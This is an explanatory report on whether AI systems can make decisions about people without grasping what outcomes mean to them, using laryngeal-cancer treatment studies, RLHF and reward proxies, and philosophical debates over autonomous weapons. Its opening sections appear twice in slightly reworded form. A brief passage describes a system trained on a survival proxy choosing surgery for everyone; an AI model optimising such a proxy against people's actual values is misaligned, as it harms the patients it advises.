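# Whether AI systems can make decisions for people without grasping what the consequences mean to them

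## What it means to grasp a consequence

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now help people make decisions about other people, such as which treatment to offer a patient or whether to release a defendant before trial. These systems can forecast the result of a choice, sometimes very accurately. The forecast alone does not show how much the result will matter to the person affected, and the system will not fall ill or go to prison. Whether people can trust such a system to advise them or decide for them is partly a philosophical question and partly an experimental one.

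The question is hard to pose clearly because "grasping" a consequence covers several abilities that people usually have together but can have separately. A surgeon who can quote the survival figures for an operation grasps something about it, and so does a patient who has never seen the figures but knows how losing his voice would change his daily life.

### Four abilities

It helps to distinguish between prediction, valuation, concern and stakes. This division is the report's own, and other writers divide the subject differently.

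*Prediction* is foreseeing what will happen if someone makes a given choice. For example, suppose a man has cancer of the voice box. His wife knows how he would feel about never speaking normally again, wants what is best for him, and will live with the result every day. She lacks only prediction. She doesn't know how long he would survive with or without an operation, so the couple go to a doctor.

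*Valuation* is knowing how good or bad an outcome is for the person it happens to. Suppose the couple's daughter is a cancer surgeon whose forecasts are excellent. She loves her father and will grieve if he dies early. But she has always assumed that conversation matters most to him, when he would give it up for a few more summers in the garden, so she will steer him towards the wrong treatment.

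*Concern* is giving weight to that person's good or harm in one's own choices, whether or not one feels anything. A swindler who sells the man a worthless cure may foresee the result and know precisely how much it will hurt, and he has his own money and liberty at stake. He still lacks concern, because he doesn't count the man's suffering as a reason against the sale.

*Stakes* are what the decider can gain, lose or suffer through the outcome. Suppose a specialist abroad gives an unpaid second opinion on an anonymous file that includes the patient's own account of his priorities. She takes his interests seriously but will never learn what happened to him. If a conscientious doctor heard of a bad result, it would make her miserable, so she would have a small stake in the outcome. This specialist won't hear of it, so she has no stake, and her advice may be no worse for that.

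The definition of concern deliberately leaves out feeling. A program that counts a patient's lost years against a treatment gives his harm weight arithmetically, and people disagree about whether that is enough. It is easier to establish that a system has no stakes, at least when it is a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Chatbots run on such models. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review of how people read human traits into AI, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) point out that people's moral decisions affect their own lives, which would not be true even of a hypothetical "moral" language model.

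They also distinguish three moral notions that are easy to confuse. Moral competence is the capacity to identify the considerations relevant to a case and to reach a suitable judgement because of them. Moral agency is acting for moral reasons and bearing responsibility for what one does. An entity has moral status if others can wrong or harm it. A system could in principle be morally competent without having moral agency or moral status.

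An older argument is about whether language models understand anything at all. Freire and colleagues retell Bender and Koller's thought experiment about a hyper-intelligent octopus that listens in on the messages of two stranded people, learns to predict them, and finally impersonates one of the pair. The octopus can keep up a plausible exchange until a reply depends on circumstances it cannot observe. Freire and colleagues contrast this with an experiment by Li and colleagues, who trained a model only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model developed an internal representation of the board, and altering that representation changed the model's behaviour. The reviewers don't think such results establish understanding in the human sense. For decisions about people, much of this argument can wait, because one can check whether a system's survival forecast is right, and whether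 it has the patient's priorities right, without first settling what understanding is.

### One forecast, two right answers

The numbers in this example are invented. A patient with cancer of the larynx can have surgery and live for 10 years without natural speech, or have radiotherapy and live for 8 years with it. The example assumes that this forecast is perfect.

Let *w* be what a year without speech is worth to him, as a fraction of a year with it. Surgery then gives him the equivalent of 10*w* years with speech, and radiotherapy gives him 8. Surgery is better only when *w* is greater than 0.8.

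A patient with *w* = 0.9 gets the equivalent of 9 years from surgery and should choose it. A patient with *w* = 0.7 gets the equivalent of only 7 and should choose radiotherapy. Both have the same tumour and the same forecast, and even a better forecast would not show which patient has which *w*. Using their average *w* of 0.8 does not help either, because the treatments then come out equal, and giving both patients the same treatment would be wrong for one of them.

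If an adviser mixes the two patients up, each loses the equivalent of one good year. In general, the loss is the difference between 10*w* and 8, so a mistake about someone close to the threshold does little damage (a patient with *w* = 0.79 who has surgery loses a tenth of a good year). The adviser's valuations can therefore be inexact, as long as they are right about the people far from the threshold.

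The usual way to measure *w* is time trade-off, in which an interviewer looks for the number of healthy years that a person finds exactly as good as a longer life in the impaired state. Someone who is indifferent between 7 years with speech and 10 without has a *w* of 0.7. *Quality compared to quantity of life in laryngeal cancer* (Hamilton, Bins and colleagues, 2015) reports the values given by 114 people who had read descriptions of life after total laryngectomy, the removal of the larynx, and after chemoradiotherapy. The values depended more on how well the treatment turned out than on which treatment it was. Good results had mean values of 0.56 after laryngectomy and 0.64 after chemoradiotherapy, while poor results had values of 0.33 and 0.32.

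Dividing 0.56 by 0.64 gives roughly 0.88, which would favour surgery in the invented example. But that is a ratio of averages, and 62% of the participants preferred chemoradiotherapy. Participants needed an average survival advantage of 2.1 years to switch, which is close to the two-year gap in the example, so one would expect people to divide over a gap of roughly that size.

The example also treats lifespans as certain, but the outcomes of real treatments are uncertain. Expected utility theory, the standard tool here, assigns each possible outcome a number for its worth to the person. Each option's value is the sum of its outcomes' numbers, each multiplied by the outcome's probability. The person's attitude to risk then becomes part of the valuation. In *Fallacy of the Five-Year Survival in Lung Cancer*, McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1978) interviewed patients with operable lung cancer.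 Surgery might offer them better five-year survival, but it carried a risk of immediate death, and the patients were quite averse to any chance of that. When the researchers combined the survival data with the patients' attitudes, radiotherapy was the better option for several of them.

### The speech-and-survival study

The dilemma in the invented example comes from a real study. McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1981), in *Speech and survival*, considered tumours that had not spread beyond the vocal cords but had made them completely immobile. About 60% of patients who had a laryngectomy were alive after three years, but without normal speech. About 30 to 40% of those who had radiation were alive after three years, with normal or nearly normal speech. The researchers interviewed 37 healthy volunteers, 12 of them firefighters and 25 middle and upper managers, and used expected utility theory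 to work out which treatment each person's preferences favoured. About 20% would have chosen radiation to keep their voices.

If that figure held for patients, always picking the treatment with the better survival would be wrong for about one person in five, however good the survival data. But the 20% represents only about seven of 37 people, and none of the 37 was ill. In *Speech and Survival*, correspondence in the same journal, Wise, Fried and colleagues (1982) called the use of healthy subjects a serious flaw because someone with a dread disease is usually anxious or depressed, and that will affect the decision. A small pilot, *Patients' priorities among treatment effects in head and neck cancer*, gave some support to this objection. It compared 19 patients with 23 controls and found differences between the groups and a lot of variation between individuals. It recommended measuring such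 values in patients.

In *Impact of a laryngectomy on quality of life* (1997), Otto and colleagues asked 46 patients who had lost their larynx to surgery, and 20% of them would have given up some life expectancy to keep their voice or their earlier quality of life. I wouldn't read much into the match with the volunteers' 20%, since the questions differed and both samples were small.

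## What it means to grasp a consequence

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now help people make decisions about others, such as which treatment to offer a patient or whether to release a defendant before trial. These systems can forecast the result of a choice, sometimes very accurately. But a forecast alone does not show how much the result will matter to the person who has to live with it, and the system will not itself fall ill or go to prison. Whether people can trust such a system to advise them or decide for them is partly a philosophical question and partly an experimental one.

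The question is hard to state precisely because "grasping" a consequence covers several abilities that people usually have together but can have separately. A surgeon who can quote the survival figures for an operation has grasped something about it, and so has a patient who has never seen the figures but knows how losing his voice would affect his daily life.

### Four abilities

It helps to distinguish prediction, valuation, concern and stakes. These four categories are this report's own, and other writers divide the subject differently.

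*Prediction* is foreseeing what will happen if someone makes a given choice. Suppose a man has cancer of the larynx (the voice box). His wife knows how he would feel about never speaking normally again, wants what is best for him, and will live with the result every day. The only thing she lacks is prediction. She has no idea how long he would survive with or without an operation, which is why the couple go to a doctor.

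*Valuation* is knowing how good or bad an outcome is for the person it happens to. Suppose the couple's daughter is a cancer surgeon. She forecasts outcomes very well, loves her father, and will grieve if he dies early. But she has always assumed that conversation matters most to him. He would actually give it up for a few more summers in the garden, so she will steer him towards the wrong treatment.

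*Concern* means giving weight in one's own choices to the good or harm done to the person affected, whether or not one feels anything. A swindler who sells a sick man a worthless cure may foresee the result and know exactly how much it will hurt him, and the swindler has his own money and liberty at stake. He still lacks concern, because he doesn't count the man's suffering as a reason against the sale.

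*Stakes* are what the decider can gain, lose or suffer through the outcome. Imagine a specialist abroad who gives an unpaid second opinion on an anonymous file that includes the patient's own account of his priorities. She takes his interests seriously, but she has no stake in the outcome because she will never learn what became of him. She would have a small stake if she were going to find out, since a bad result would make her miserable. Her advice may be just as good without one.

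The definition of concern deliberately leaves out feeling. A program that counts a patient's lost years against a treatment gives his harm arithmetical weight, and people disagree about whether that is enough. It is easier to establish that language models have nothing at stake. These models, which chatbots run on, are programs that have learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026), a review of how people read human traits into AI, points out that people's moral decisions affect their own lives, which would not be true even of a hypothetical "moral" language model.

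They also distinguish three moral notions that are easy to confuse. Moral competence is the capacity to identify the considerations relevant to a case and reach a suitable judgement because of them. Moral agency is acting for moral reasons and being responsible for what one does. An entity has moral status if others can harm it or owe it consideration. A system could in principle have moral competence without moral agency or moral status.

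Researchers disagree about whether language models understand anything at all. Freire and colleagues retell Bender and Koller's thought experiment about a hyper-intelligent octopus that observes the messages of two stranded people, learns to predict them, and eventually impersonates one of the pair. The octopus can keep up a plausible exchange until a reply depends on circumstances it cannot observe. An experiment by Li and colleagues offers evidence for the other side. They trained a model only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, and it developed an internal representation of the board. When they altered that representation, the model's behaviour changed. Freire and colleagues don't think such results establish understanding in the human sense. Much of this argument can be set aside for decisions about people, because one can check whether a system has correctly forecast a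 patient's survival and identified the patient's priorities without first settling what understanding is.

### One forecast, two right answers

The numbers in this example are invented. A patient with cancer of the larynx can have surgery and live for 10 years without natural speech, or have radiotherapy and live for 8 years with it. The example assumes that this forecast is perfect.

Let *w* be what a year without speech is worth to him, as a fraction of a year with it. Surgery then gives him the equivalent of 10*w* years with speech, and radiotherapy gives him 8. Surgery is better only when 10*w* is greater than 8, so *w* must be greater than 0.8.

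A patient with *w* = 0.9 gets the equivalent of 9 years from surgery and should choose it. A patient with *w* = 0.7 gets only 7 and should choose radiotherapy. They have the same tumour and the same forecast, and no improvement in the forecast would show which treatment each should choose. Using their average *w* doesn't help either, because the treatments are exactly equal at 0.8, and giving both patients the same one would be wrong for one of them.

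If an adviser mixes the two patients up, each loses the equivalent of one good year. In general the loss is the difference between 10*w* and 8, so a mistake about someone close to the threshold does little damage (a patient with *w* = 0.79 who has surgery loses a tenth of a good year). Valuation therefore doesn't need to be exact, as long as it is right about people far from the threshold.

One way to measure *w* is the time trade-off method, in which an interviewer looks for the number of healthy years that a person finds exactly as good as a longer life in the impaired state. Someone who is indifferent between 7 years with speech and 10 without has a *w* of 0.7. *Quality compared to quantity of life in laryngeal cancer* (Hamilton, Bins and colleagues, 2015) used this method with 114 people, who judged descriptions of life after total laryngectomy, the removal of the larynx, and after chemoradiotherapy.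 Their answers depended more on how well the treatment turned out than on which treatment it was. Good results had a mean value of 0.56 for laryngectomy and 0.64 for chemoradiotherapy, while poor results had 0.33 and 0.32.

Dividing 0.56 by 0.64 gives roughly 0.88, which would favour surgery in the invented example. But that is a ratio of averages, and 62% of the participants preferred chemoradiotherapy. Participants needed an average survival advantage of 2.1 years to switch, close to the two-year gap in the example, so a gap of that size would probably divide people.

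The example also treats lifespans as certain, but the outcomes of real treatments are not. In expected utility theory, the standard tool here, each possible outcome gets a number for its worth to the person, and an option's value is the sum of these numbers weighted by their probabilities. Attitudes to risk then become part of the valuation. McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1978), in *Fallacy of the Five-Year Survival in Lung Cancer*, interviewed patients with operable lung cancer and found them quite averse to any risk of immediate death. Surgery might offer better five-year survival, but it carried that risk. When the researchers combined the survival data with the patients' attitudes, radiotherapy was the better option for several of them.

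### The speech-and-survival study

The dilemma in the invented example comes from a real study. *Speech and survival* (McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker, 1981) considered tumours that had not spread beyond the vocal cords but had made them completely immobile. About 60% of patients who had a laryngectomy were alive after three years, without normal speech. With radiation the figure was 30 to 40%, and speech stayed normal or nearly so. The researchers interviewed 37 healthy volunteers (12 firefighters and 25 middle and upper managers) and used expected utility theory to analyse their preferences. About 20% would have chosen radiation to keep their voices.

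If that 20% held for patients, a rule of always picking the treatment with the better survival would be wrong for about one person in five, however good the survival data. But the figure represents only about seven of 37 people, and none of the 37 had the disease. Wise, Fried and colleagues (1982), in *Speech and Survival*, correspondence in the same journal, called the lack of patients a serious flaw because someone with such a cancer is usually anxious or depressed, which will affect the decision.

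In *Impact of a laryngectomy on quality of life* (1997), Otto and colleagues asked laryngectomy patients themselves, and 20% of the 46 said they would have given up some life expectancy to keep their voice or their earlier quality of life. The match with the volunteers' 20% may be luck, since both samples were small. The more telling result is that six of 13 health care providers (46%) thought patients would make that trade. These professionals knew the treatments but misjudged how patients valued the outcomes.

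Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn (2012) describe similar gaps elsewhere in medicine in *Stop the silent misdiagnosis*. Doctors believed that 71% of breast cancer patients rated keeping the breast as a top priority, but only 7% did. They also believed that 96% of patients considering chemotherapy rated living as long as possible as a top priority, but only 59% did. Because doctors overestimated both priorities, no single correction, such as giving less weight to survival, would fix their advice. Professionals' views are sometimes closer to patients'. In Cancer Research UK's *A study looking at how people with cancer of the larynx make decisions about treatment*, about two in three participants chose chemoradiation and one in three chose surgery, with a similar split among patients and professionals. However, a doctor could get these proportions right and still be wrong about a particular patient.

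In *Treatment Priorities in Patients With a History of Laryngeal Cancer*, Upton, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) gave 151 treated patients 15 choices each between packages of outcomes, and estimated how much each feature influenced their choices. Swallowing accounted for 25.7%, lifespan for 21.5%, and voice, in fifth place, for only 9.2%. In the team's earlier survey of healthy people, voice had come second, behind lifespan, though the team warns against comparing the two surveys directly. It suggests that swallowing matters so much to patients partly because people expect cancer of the "voice box" to affect the voice, and may not know how treatment can affect their ability to eat. If so, a question that offers only a choice between years of life and speech leaves out swallowing, which survivors care about most.

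The survivors' answers aren't simply correct either, because they come from people who lived and had already been through a treatment, and a new patient may weigh things differently. Suppose a man's *w* is 0.7 before surgery and 0.9 a year later, because he has got used to his new voice. Surgery was then the wrong choice by his earlier valuation and the right one by his later one, and the definition of valuation doesn't settle which should count. The measurement is also delicate. *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (McNeil, Pauker and colleagues, 1982) studied how the presentation of treatment results influences the choice between surgery and radiation for lung cancer.

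The 1981 survival figures are too old to guide a patient today. Upton and colleagues trace the change to a 1991 trial that established larynx-preserving treatment as an accepted alternative to surgery. They note that the two may now control the cancer equally well for tumours of the stage McNeil studied.

### Recommending, deciding and undoing

An adviser who only recommends doesn't need to give *w* a value. "Surgery is better for you if a year without speech is worth more than four-fifths of a year with it" is sound advice to both patients in the invented example. A decider has to give *w* a value, if only by default. For example, choosing on survival alone amounts to setting *w* at 1.

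Mulley and colleagues draw the line in much the same place. When a well-informed patient announces a choice that fits his stated priorities, the doctor has nothing to infer. When a patient asks what to do, the doctor owes him a recommendation, and should base it on what he would choose if he were fully informed. (Forecasting that for an individual is a research problem of its own.)

In practice, a recommendation can become a decision. Upton and colleagues cite research in which patients with head and neck cancer often decided just "to do something" and trusted their physician instead of choosing a treatment themselves. Likewise, human review lets a person check a machine's decision or recommendation and overturn it, but if the reviewer always goes along with the machine, the machine is making the decision.

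The harm from a mistaken valuation also depends on whether the choice can be undone. Removing the larynx is permanent, but a patient who starts with chemoradiotherapy may still be able to have surgery if the cancer returns, as 37 of the 151 patients in the 2026 study did. This later surgery carries a higher risk of complications, and five-year disease-specific survival after it was 48 to 57% in the research the team cites. An adviser who is unsure of *w* therefore has a reason, though a limited one, to favour the more reversible option.

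Somebody also has to notice a mistake before it can be undone. Mulley and colleagues describe two women who have unnecessary breast surgery. Linda never had cancer. The hospital had mixed up her biopsy results, and it opens an inquiry at once. Susan, who is 78 and has heart failure, did have cancer, but she would have declined the operation if she had considered the alternatives. She regrets it privately, and nobody investigates. A doctor or a machine that learns only from recorded errors would learn from Linda's case but not from Susan's.

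### The same problem in a machine

AI systems also differ in whether they recommend or decide. Most early chatbots only produced text, while an *agent* can also take actions through tools. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), an agenda with more than 100 contributors, describes agents as making plans and carrying out multi-step tasks, such as creating files or acting on the web, with little or no human oversight. If an agent's valuation is wrong, there may be nobody to object before it acts.

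Developers often train AI systems with a *reward*, a number that training pushes the system to maximize. They have to compute it from something they can measure, which is often a *proxy*, a stand-in for what matters. Years of survival, for example, are a proxy for a good outcome. A system rewarded for years of survival would choose surgery for everyone in the invented example, including the patient with *w* = 0.7, and more training would only make it do so more reliably. Pauker and McNeil (1981) had already argued, in *Impact of patient preferences on the selection of therapy*, that two of medicine's own measures, five-year survival and life expectancy, ignore what patients prefer.

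*Alignment* is the work of making AI systems match the intended behaviour, goals and values. Casper and colleagues add that the "current emphasis tends to be on behaviour", which is easier to observe than a goal. *Value learning*, the part of alignment most relevant to *w*, covers methods by which a system infers what people want or value from their behaviour, words or feedback. Researchers have built formal models of how this inference could work.

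The best-known method of training on human feedback is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. People compare or rate a language model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. The raters usually judge only the answer, without seeing what happens to a person who follows it, so their approval is also a proxy. A rater could prefer a clear, kindly worded case for surgery without knowing whether the patient who asked had a *w* of 0.9 or 0.7.

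## Philosophical arguments about judging without anything at stake

Suppose a machine knows that one patient would give up two years of life to keep his voice and that another wouldn't, and it recommends treatments accordingly. Some philosophers think this machine would still lack something a decision-maker needs, though they disagree about what.

The philosophical arguments support two different conclusions. The first is that a system with no feelings and nothing to lose will decide badly. The second is that it wrongs people by deciding their fate, even when it decides well. If a machine's decisions always matched those of a wise and humane person, it would not be deciding badly, so any remaining objection would have to be that it wrongs people.

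Critics of AI often don't separate understanding from respect. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots, for example, objects that machines "could not understand or respect the value of life". A machine that doesn't understand the value of life may kill the wrong people, but even one that kills only legitimate targets would, on this view, wrong them if it didn't respect the value of their lives.

### Calculation and judgement

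Joseph Weizenbaum was a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning people's statements back into questions. It alarmed him that people confided in the program and that some psychiatrists hoped to automate therapy. His book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) makes roughly this argument:

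1. Some decisions, such as a judge's sentence or a psychiatrist's treatment of a patient, call for an understanding of people that comes from living a human life.
2. A computer doesn't live a human life. It can only calculate with what somebody has managed to make explicit.
3. So people should not hand such decisions to computers.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, asked what a judge knows that nobody could tell a computer. Weizenbaum thought the question was obscene. He believed that people know things they cannot put into a program, and that they should keep some jobs from computers even if computers could do them.

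The second premise fits older programs that follow rules somebody wrote down, but not today's systems, which learn from examples. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Make High-Stakes Decisions*, DeVita describes a proposal by Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg for deciding who should get a donated kidney. They would survey people to find out which features of a case matter morally, such as a patient's age or time on the waiting list. They would then remove features that reflect bias, such as race, and train a system on the corrected judgements while holding it to explicit ethical rules. Nobody would have to say in advance exactly how much each feature counts.

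DeVita doubts that this could work for harder cases. He imagines an emergency department after a motorway pile-up, where doctors must revise their priorities as patients arrive and get worse. He thinks the mixture of facts and moral demands is too complex to compute, and that doctors cope with it through moral knowledge gained from living among other people. But part of his evidence is that he cannot say what data structures would capture a doctor's reasoning. That is a serious problem for a programmer who has to write the reasoning down, but a much smaller one for a system that learns patterns from examples, although such a system would need testing to check whether it had learned the right ones.

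A better version of the worry is about proxies. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, imagines a programmer who wants a robot not to make people suffer and so tells it not to make them cry. The robot would then refuse to vaccinate children. The programmer can add an exception for vaccines, but the robot is still following the proxy, and it will go wrong again in some situation that nobody thought of. A system that learns from human judgements is less crude, but it still learns a proxy for what those judgements were about.

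None of this depends on the machine's lack of feeling. Semler (2025) points out in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* that if the trouble is that nobody can reduce morality to rules, then it lies in how people program machines. Weizenbaum's more cautious conclusion still stands, and it can be revised if the evidence changes. He wrote that because nobody yet knew how to make computers wise, nobody should yet give them tasks that demand wisdom.

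### Caring about getting it right

The philosopher John Haugeland wrote in *Understanding Natural Language* (1979) that the trouble with AI is that computers "don't give a damn". He meant partly that, to understand an ordinary story about a man's humiliation, readers rely on having lives of their own and a self-image they would hate to lose.

In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith distinguishes *reckoning*, which is what present computers do and can be extremely powerful, from *judgement*. On his account, someone who judges a situation holds her description of it answerable to how things really are, and gives the description up if it doesn't fit. She does this only if it matters to her whether she is right. Smith argues that nothing matters to present AI systems, so they reckon without judging. He doesn't claim that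 people could never build a machine that judges.

In the case of Linda's mixed-up biopsy results, a program could classify the tissue perfectly and never raise the possibility that it came from someone else. A doctor with judgement in Smith's sense remembers that the result is supposed to be about an actual woman, and she stops and checks if it doesn't fit what she finds when she examines Linda.

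The hospital's staff presumably cared about Linda, though, and they operated anyway. A program that compared the DNA in the sample with the patient's would have caught the mistake without caring about anything. Smith could answer that somebody who did care had to think of that check, and that no list of checks covers every way a record can be wrong. This answer is plausible, and it implies that reckoning systems will do worst in situations their designers didn't foresee, which is again a testable prediction about bad decisions.

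"Caring" is also ambiguous. A pathologist can care a lot about whether a diagnosis is true but very little about the patient, and neither kind of caring requires her to have anything to lose.

### Judges with no interest in the case

Courts treat a stake in the outcome as a reason to disqualify a judge. In *Dimes v Grand Junction Canal* (1852), the House of Lords set aside a decree in favour of a canal company because the Lord Chancellor who made it, Lord Cottenham, owned shares in the company. The Lords relied on the principle that nobody may judge their own cause, and did not suppose that the shares had influenced him.

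This rule would be counterproductive if a stake in the outcome generally made people judge better. The specialist with the anonymous file is in much the same position as a judge who has no stake in the case.

Someone on Haugeland's side can reply that the rule excludes only an interest in the particular case. Even without his shares, Lord Cottenham would have lived under the law he applied. He could have disgraced himself with a corrupt decision, and he knew what it was like to lose something. An AI system lacks this general vulnerability as well as any interest in the particular case.

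That is true, but it matters what the vulnerability is for. If its purpose is to deter careless or corrupt decisions, people can get some of the same effect by holding the system's developers and users responsible, since they have reputations and money to lose. If its purpose is to teach the judge what loss means, the argument is about knowledge rather than stakes.

Examples from war support both sides of the argument. In *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013), Christof Heyns, then the United Nations' expert on unlawful killings, examined robotic weapons that can select and attack targets without further human intervention. He notes that a soldier who can't tell whether a stranger is a combatant may shoot at once, out of an instinct to survive. A robot could move closer and fire only if the stranger fired first. But people's aversion to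 dying, to losing relatives and to killing helps keep their governments from going to war, so weapons that spare one side those losses may make war easier to choose.

A stake seems able to improve a decision when the decider loses along with the people affected, and to corrupt it when the decider gains at their expense. The soldier's fear sets his interests against the stranger's, as the Lord Chancellor's shares set his against those of the company's opponent. A population that dreads losing its sons, by contrast, has its own reason to avoid a war that would also kill people on the other side. Neither effect applies to a machine that has no stake in the decision.

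### Whether understanding pain requires feeling it

Véliz thinks the missing ingredient is sentience, by which she means at least the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. Philosophers use the word *zombie* for an imaginary creature that behaves exactly like a person but has no experiences. A moral zombie would donate to charity and protect vulnerable people without ever feeling empathy or guilt. She argues that such a creature could not be a moral agent and that algorithms are like it in the relevant way:

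1. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons and to answer to others for what it does.
2. Acting for moral reasons requires valuing things and understanding what it means to hurt someone.
3. An entity that feels nothing can do neither.
4. Algorithms feel nothing.
5. So algorithms are not moral agents.

Suppose someone asks a moral zombie to stop standing on her foot because it hurts. If the zombie moves but has never felt pain, Véliz doubts that it moved for the reason she gave. At most, an algorithm's values are items on a list, perhaps each with a numerical weight. That description fits a program that stores a patient's *w* as 0.7.

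Doctors treat pain they have never felt, which is the obvious objection to the third premise. A surgeon can take the loss of a larynx seriously without having lost her own. Véliz accepts this, writing that someone who has never given birth can empathise with a woman in labour because it is enough to have some sense of what pleasure and pain are like. The objection therefore shows that a decider doesn't need to have had the same experience as the patient, but not that a decider can do without experiences altogether.

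Semler imagines a robot with every useful capacity except felt experience. It could know that people in pain want the pain to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain changes what people do. It wouldn't know how pain feels from the inside, but she doesn't see why it would need that to know what it owes people. It could also recognise a reason as a reason. Her example is a man choosing between a quick way home that would injure a bystander and a slower way that would injure nobody. He has to notice the injury, count it against the quick route, and be ready to choose differently if the facts change. She argues that none of these steps requires a feeling, though feelings often help people with them.

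Semler also questions how much a little experience helps. A person who has been sad may be wrong to think that they therefore understand depression. People can see that it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, even though they can't imagine being one. Semler draws on Dror, who writes about how people can understand oppression they have not suffered. According to Dror, it matters more that someone was hurt, and perhaps how much, than what the hurt feels like. Knowing how much something hurts a person is valuation, and one way to find out is to ask them.

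Concern for others may not require feeling. Functionalists define a mental state by its role in producing behaviour, so for them a desire is a state that works with beliefs to produce action, whether or not any feeling comes with it. Semler argues that a robot could in this sense desire that other people be well off. It might even have more desires about others than about itself, since it would get no pleasure from satisfying its selfish ones.

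Véliz gives functionalists two answers. The first is that engineers may never build a full functional equivalent of a moral person, because of the problem with proxies. The second, which she considers more important, is that if people start to blame algorithms, the humans who designed and deployed them will escape responsibility. This is a good reason to keep blaming the humans, but it doesn't show that a machine isn't a moral agent, because it concerns only the effects of calling it one.

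She also writes that we can't persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons and can only program it one way or another. This has become harder to maintain since 2021, because people now routinely give language models reasons in ordinary words, and the models often change their answers. She could reply that the words affect the model as an input and not as reasons. But she would then need a test for the difference other than the system's behavior, and the test she offers is feeling, which is the point in dispute.

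Semler's position has a gap too. Everyone in her examples can feel something, and she acknowledges that no existing entity has moral understanding without consciousness, so her claim is partly speculative. She mainly shifts the burden of proof to those who think feeling is necessary, who should explain why knowing that pain is bad isn't enough and how some acquaintance with pain would supply what is missing. Véliz offers the start of an explanation, which is that people imagine the consequences of an act, flinch at the harm, and so feel moved to avoid it. But this describes how people come to care about harm and leaves open whether there is another way. Semler's argument also gives little support to relying on the systems people use today, since her robot is only a possibility in principle and she says that simple chatbots don't qualify as moral agents.

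### Acting for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser wanted an objection to autonomous weapons that better engineering could not remove. As Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots* (2015) explains, they thought earlier objections tended to depend on the weapons' shortcomings. Their paper, *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), therefore assumes for the sake of argument that the machines could decide as well as people.

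Purves and his colleagues ask readers to imagine two soldiers. One joins an army because he wants to kill people of a certain race, but only ever kills legitimate enemy combatants. The other is a sociopath who obeys the laws of war but is unmoved by any moral reason. Most people would object to an army policy of sending such soldiers to fight, even if they had never killed unlawfully. The researchers infer that whoever makes life-and-death decisions ought to make them for the right reasons. They argue that a machine cannot act for any reason at all, because it has no beliefs or desires in the full sense. They conclude that there is always something wrong with letting a machine decide whom to kill.

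Semler would say that a machine can act for reasons. If it believes that helping a stranger is right and desires to do what is right, then it helps for a moral reason, whether or not it feels anything. The dispute then returns to what beliefs and desires are. Other critics accept that machines have no reasons but reject the conclusion. *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill* (2022) argues that real soldiers are likely to act for the right reasons but may not, whereas a machine cannot act for the wrong ones. If so, the machine is preferable to real soldiers, though not to ideal ones. The argument partly applies to medicine. A surgeon may recommend an operation because she earns more from it, whereas a program has no income, although the company selling it does.

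The stronger argument on the other side is reliability. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that autonomous weapons could behave better than people in war. *In defense of virtuous autonomous systems* supports him, and stresses that the weapons should be measured against the average human soldier, not moral perfection. It cites a US Army medical study from the Iraq War in which troops admitted to committing war crimes, or to seeing them and not reporting them, in numbers the paper calls staggering.

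Suppose that human soldiers would wrongly kill ten civilians in a campaign and that machines would wrongly kill six. Someone who still prefers the soldiers has to hold that having the killing done for the right reasons is worth four civilian lives. Purves and his colleagues don't commit themselves to that. They say that their objection to the machines always carries some weight, but that a large enough reduction in mistakes could outweigh it. They even accept the strange consequence that a landmine able to tell soldiers from civilians would be open to an objection that an ordinary mine escapes, because only the first chooses whom to kill. They would weigh that objection against the civilians the mine spared.

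Arguments from reliability depend on counting mistakes, however, and some mistakes are easier to count than others. Investigators can at least try to establish how many civilians died. Nobody investigated Susan's breast operation, so it would not appear in any comparison between her doctors and a machine. A system could have the better record because the comparison leaves out the decisions it makes worst.

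### Whom a machine's decision might wrong

Heyns goes further than Purves and his colleagues. He allows that robots might comply with the laws of war and, on average, save lives, but asks whether it is inherently wrong to let them decide whom to kill. If it is, he writes, no other consideration can justify using them.

Heyns starts from the belief that a human being must make each decision to use lethal force and, in doing so, accept responsibility for the lives lost. That requires deliberation by someone who can appreciate the loss. He argues that machines "lack morality and mortality", so they should not have power over human life and death. He also warns in his report that letting robots kill people may devalue life itself. In a statement the same year, quoted in CRIN's *UN expert calls for a moratorium on lethal autonomous robots*, he spoke of protecting "the value of life and human dignity".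 Heyns (2017), in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, made the right to dignity an explicit part of the argument.

The mention of mortality is unusual. It makes having a life to lose a condition for taking one, so the objection is to the machine's lack of stakes itself. But it is unclear what difference it makes to the target that the person deciding is mortal. A drone operator can die, but not in the attack he is carrying out. If his mortality matters because it lets him understand what he is taking away, the argument relies on Véliz's claim that understanding requires experience. If it matters because combatants should share the risk, the drone operator fails the condition too. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, admit that critics have struggled to explain why it should matter so much whether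 a machine or a human kills a combatant. They ask whether the usual concerns differ at all from concerns about long-distance weapons under human control.

One possible explanation draws on Kant's principle that nobody should treat a human being as a mere object. *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018), on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, discusses this argument and asks what it means to say that such weapons are incompatible with dignity. Writers who share the unease disagree about who is wronged. Proponents of the dignity argument usually say it is the person killed. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Human Dignity* argues instead that it is the living, because people give up something essential to themselves when they delegate the responsibility to think about complex questions of value. Closer To Truth's *Non-conscious on conscious violence* suggests that sending non-conscious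 agents to attack conscious ones undermines norms that are important to people but does not necessarily violate anyone's dignity. Given this disagreement, the intuition that something is wrong looks firmer than any of the theories offered to explain it.

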